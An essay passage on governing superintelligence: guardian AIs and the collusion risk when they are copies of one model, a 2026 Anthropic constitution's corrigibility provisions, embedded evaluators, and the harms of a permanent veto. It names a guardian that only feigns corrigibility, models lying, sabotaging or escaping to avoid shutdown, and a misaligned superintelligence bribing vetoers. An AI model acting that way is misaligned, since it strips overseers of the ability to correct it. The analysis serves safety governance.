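Letting any one guardian block an action makes sense when the action is irreversible, because allowing a forbidden action is then usually worse than stopping an approved one. But the 0.1 per cent chance of a forbidden action getting through depends on the guardians failing independently and not colluding. If they were copies of one model, the chance would be 10 per cent no matter how many guardians had to object to block an action.

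Guardians don't remove the need for corrigibility, because people would still need each guardian to accept correction. But a single success could matter more, since one corrigible guardian, already in place and strong enough, could protect people from many systems that were not corrigible. If that guardian only appeared to be corrigible, it could take away every other power people had kept.

### What developers now promise

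In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks them to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the present period of AI development. A model may disagree and openly refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to avoid correction or shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without knowing it.

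This goes further than the off-switch game, because Anthropic wants a model to accept correction even when it is confident that it is right. But a written instruction doesn't show that training has made a model willing to accept correction, and good test results from present models may not carry over to a superintelligence. The instruction mainly protects Anthropic's ability to correct its models, so the public depends on the company to use that ability well.

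Kolt points out that obeying the law is not among the constitution's hard constraints, the few rules Claude models are never supposed to break. He also notes that several Claude models helped write the document, often supplying first drafts. Humans at Anthropic still decided what to publish, but this is an early example of AI helping to write the rules that govern it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

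Embedded evaluators could detect a dangerous project much earlier than outsiders. They could block it only if they had the authority to stop a training run, or if a government acted on their warning. Slower development would allow more time to test corrigibility and build the locks, laws and guardians that a veto over a superintelligence needs, but it would not itself give anyone that veto. Promises to embed evaluators and to slow development are both voluntary, and a company that thought it was losing a race might abandon them.

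### How a permanent veto could do harm

Even a veto that worked perfectly could lead to many deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If a superintelligence offered a safe way to end the disease and a frightened council refused it for five years, about three million people would die. The council's members might never have to face the victims' families, and if they rejected the plan without a trial, nobody could prove that it would have worked.

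From the middle of the seventeenth century, any member of the Polish parliament could use a veto to end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers bribed deputies to block reforms, and by the time Poland abolished the veto in 1791, the country was too weak to defend itself. Within four years, Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what was left of it.

A human veto over AI would be open to similar abuse. If any of 200 people could block a plan, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of taking a bribe, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one would accept. A misaligned superintelligence could pay someone to veto repairs to its rival. Requiring a majority to block a plan would make bribery harder but would let the majority ignore a small group that the plan would hurt.

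Giving fewer people the veto creates a different danger. If hospitals, farms and power stations all depended on AI, ten people who could switch it off could demand almost anything in return for leaving it on. Kolt warns that whoever controls AI enforcement could also use it to crush dissent, since AI could detect and punish even the smallest offence. If that group also controlled a corrigible superintelligence, its obedience would make their rule harder to overthrow. O'Keefe and colleagues' limit on illegal orders would help, as long as that group couldn't rewrite the law.

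Some of these risks come from having one permanent veto over everything. The right to refuse a change to one's own body is hard to use against anyone else, so people could keep it permanently. A veto over medicines or new technologies could expire after two years unless a different group of people, perhaps chosen by lot, renewed it. People can usually approve a plan later if they refuse it now, but they cannot undo an irreversible one, so it would be reasonable to require more agreement to release the virus than to reject it. But each of these rules needs something to enforce it, and a superintelligence that could ignore the parents' refusal could also ignore the expiry date.
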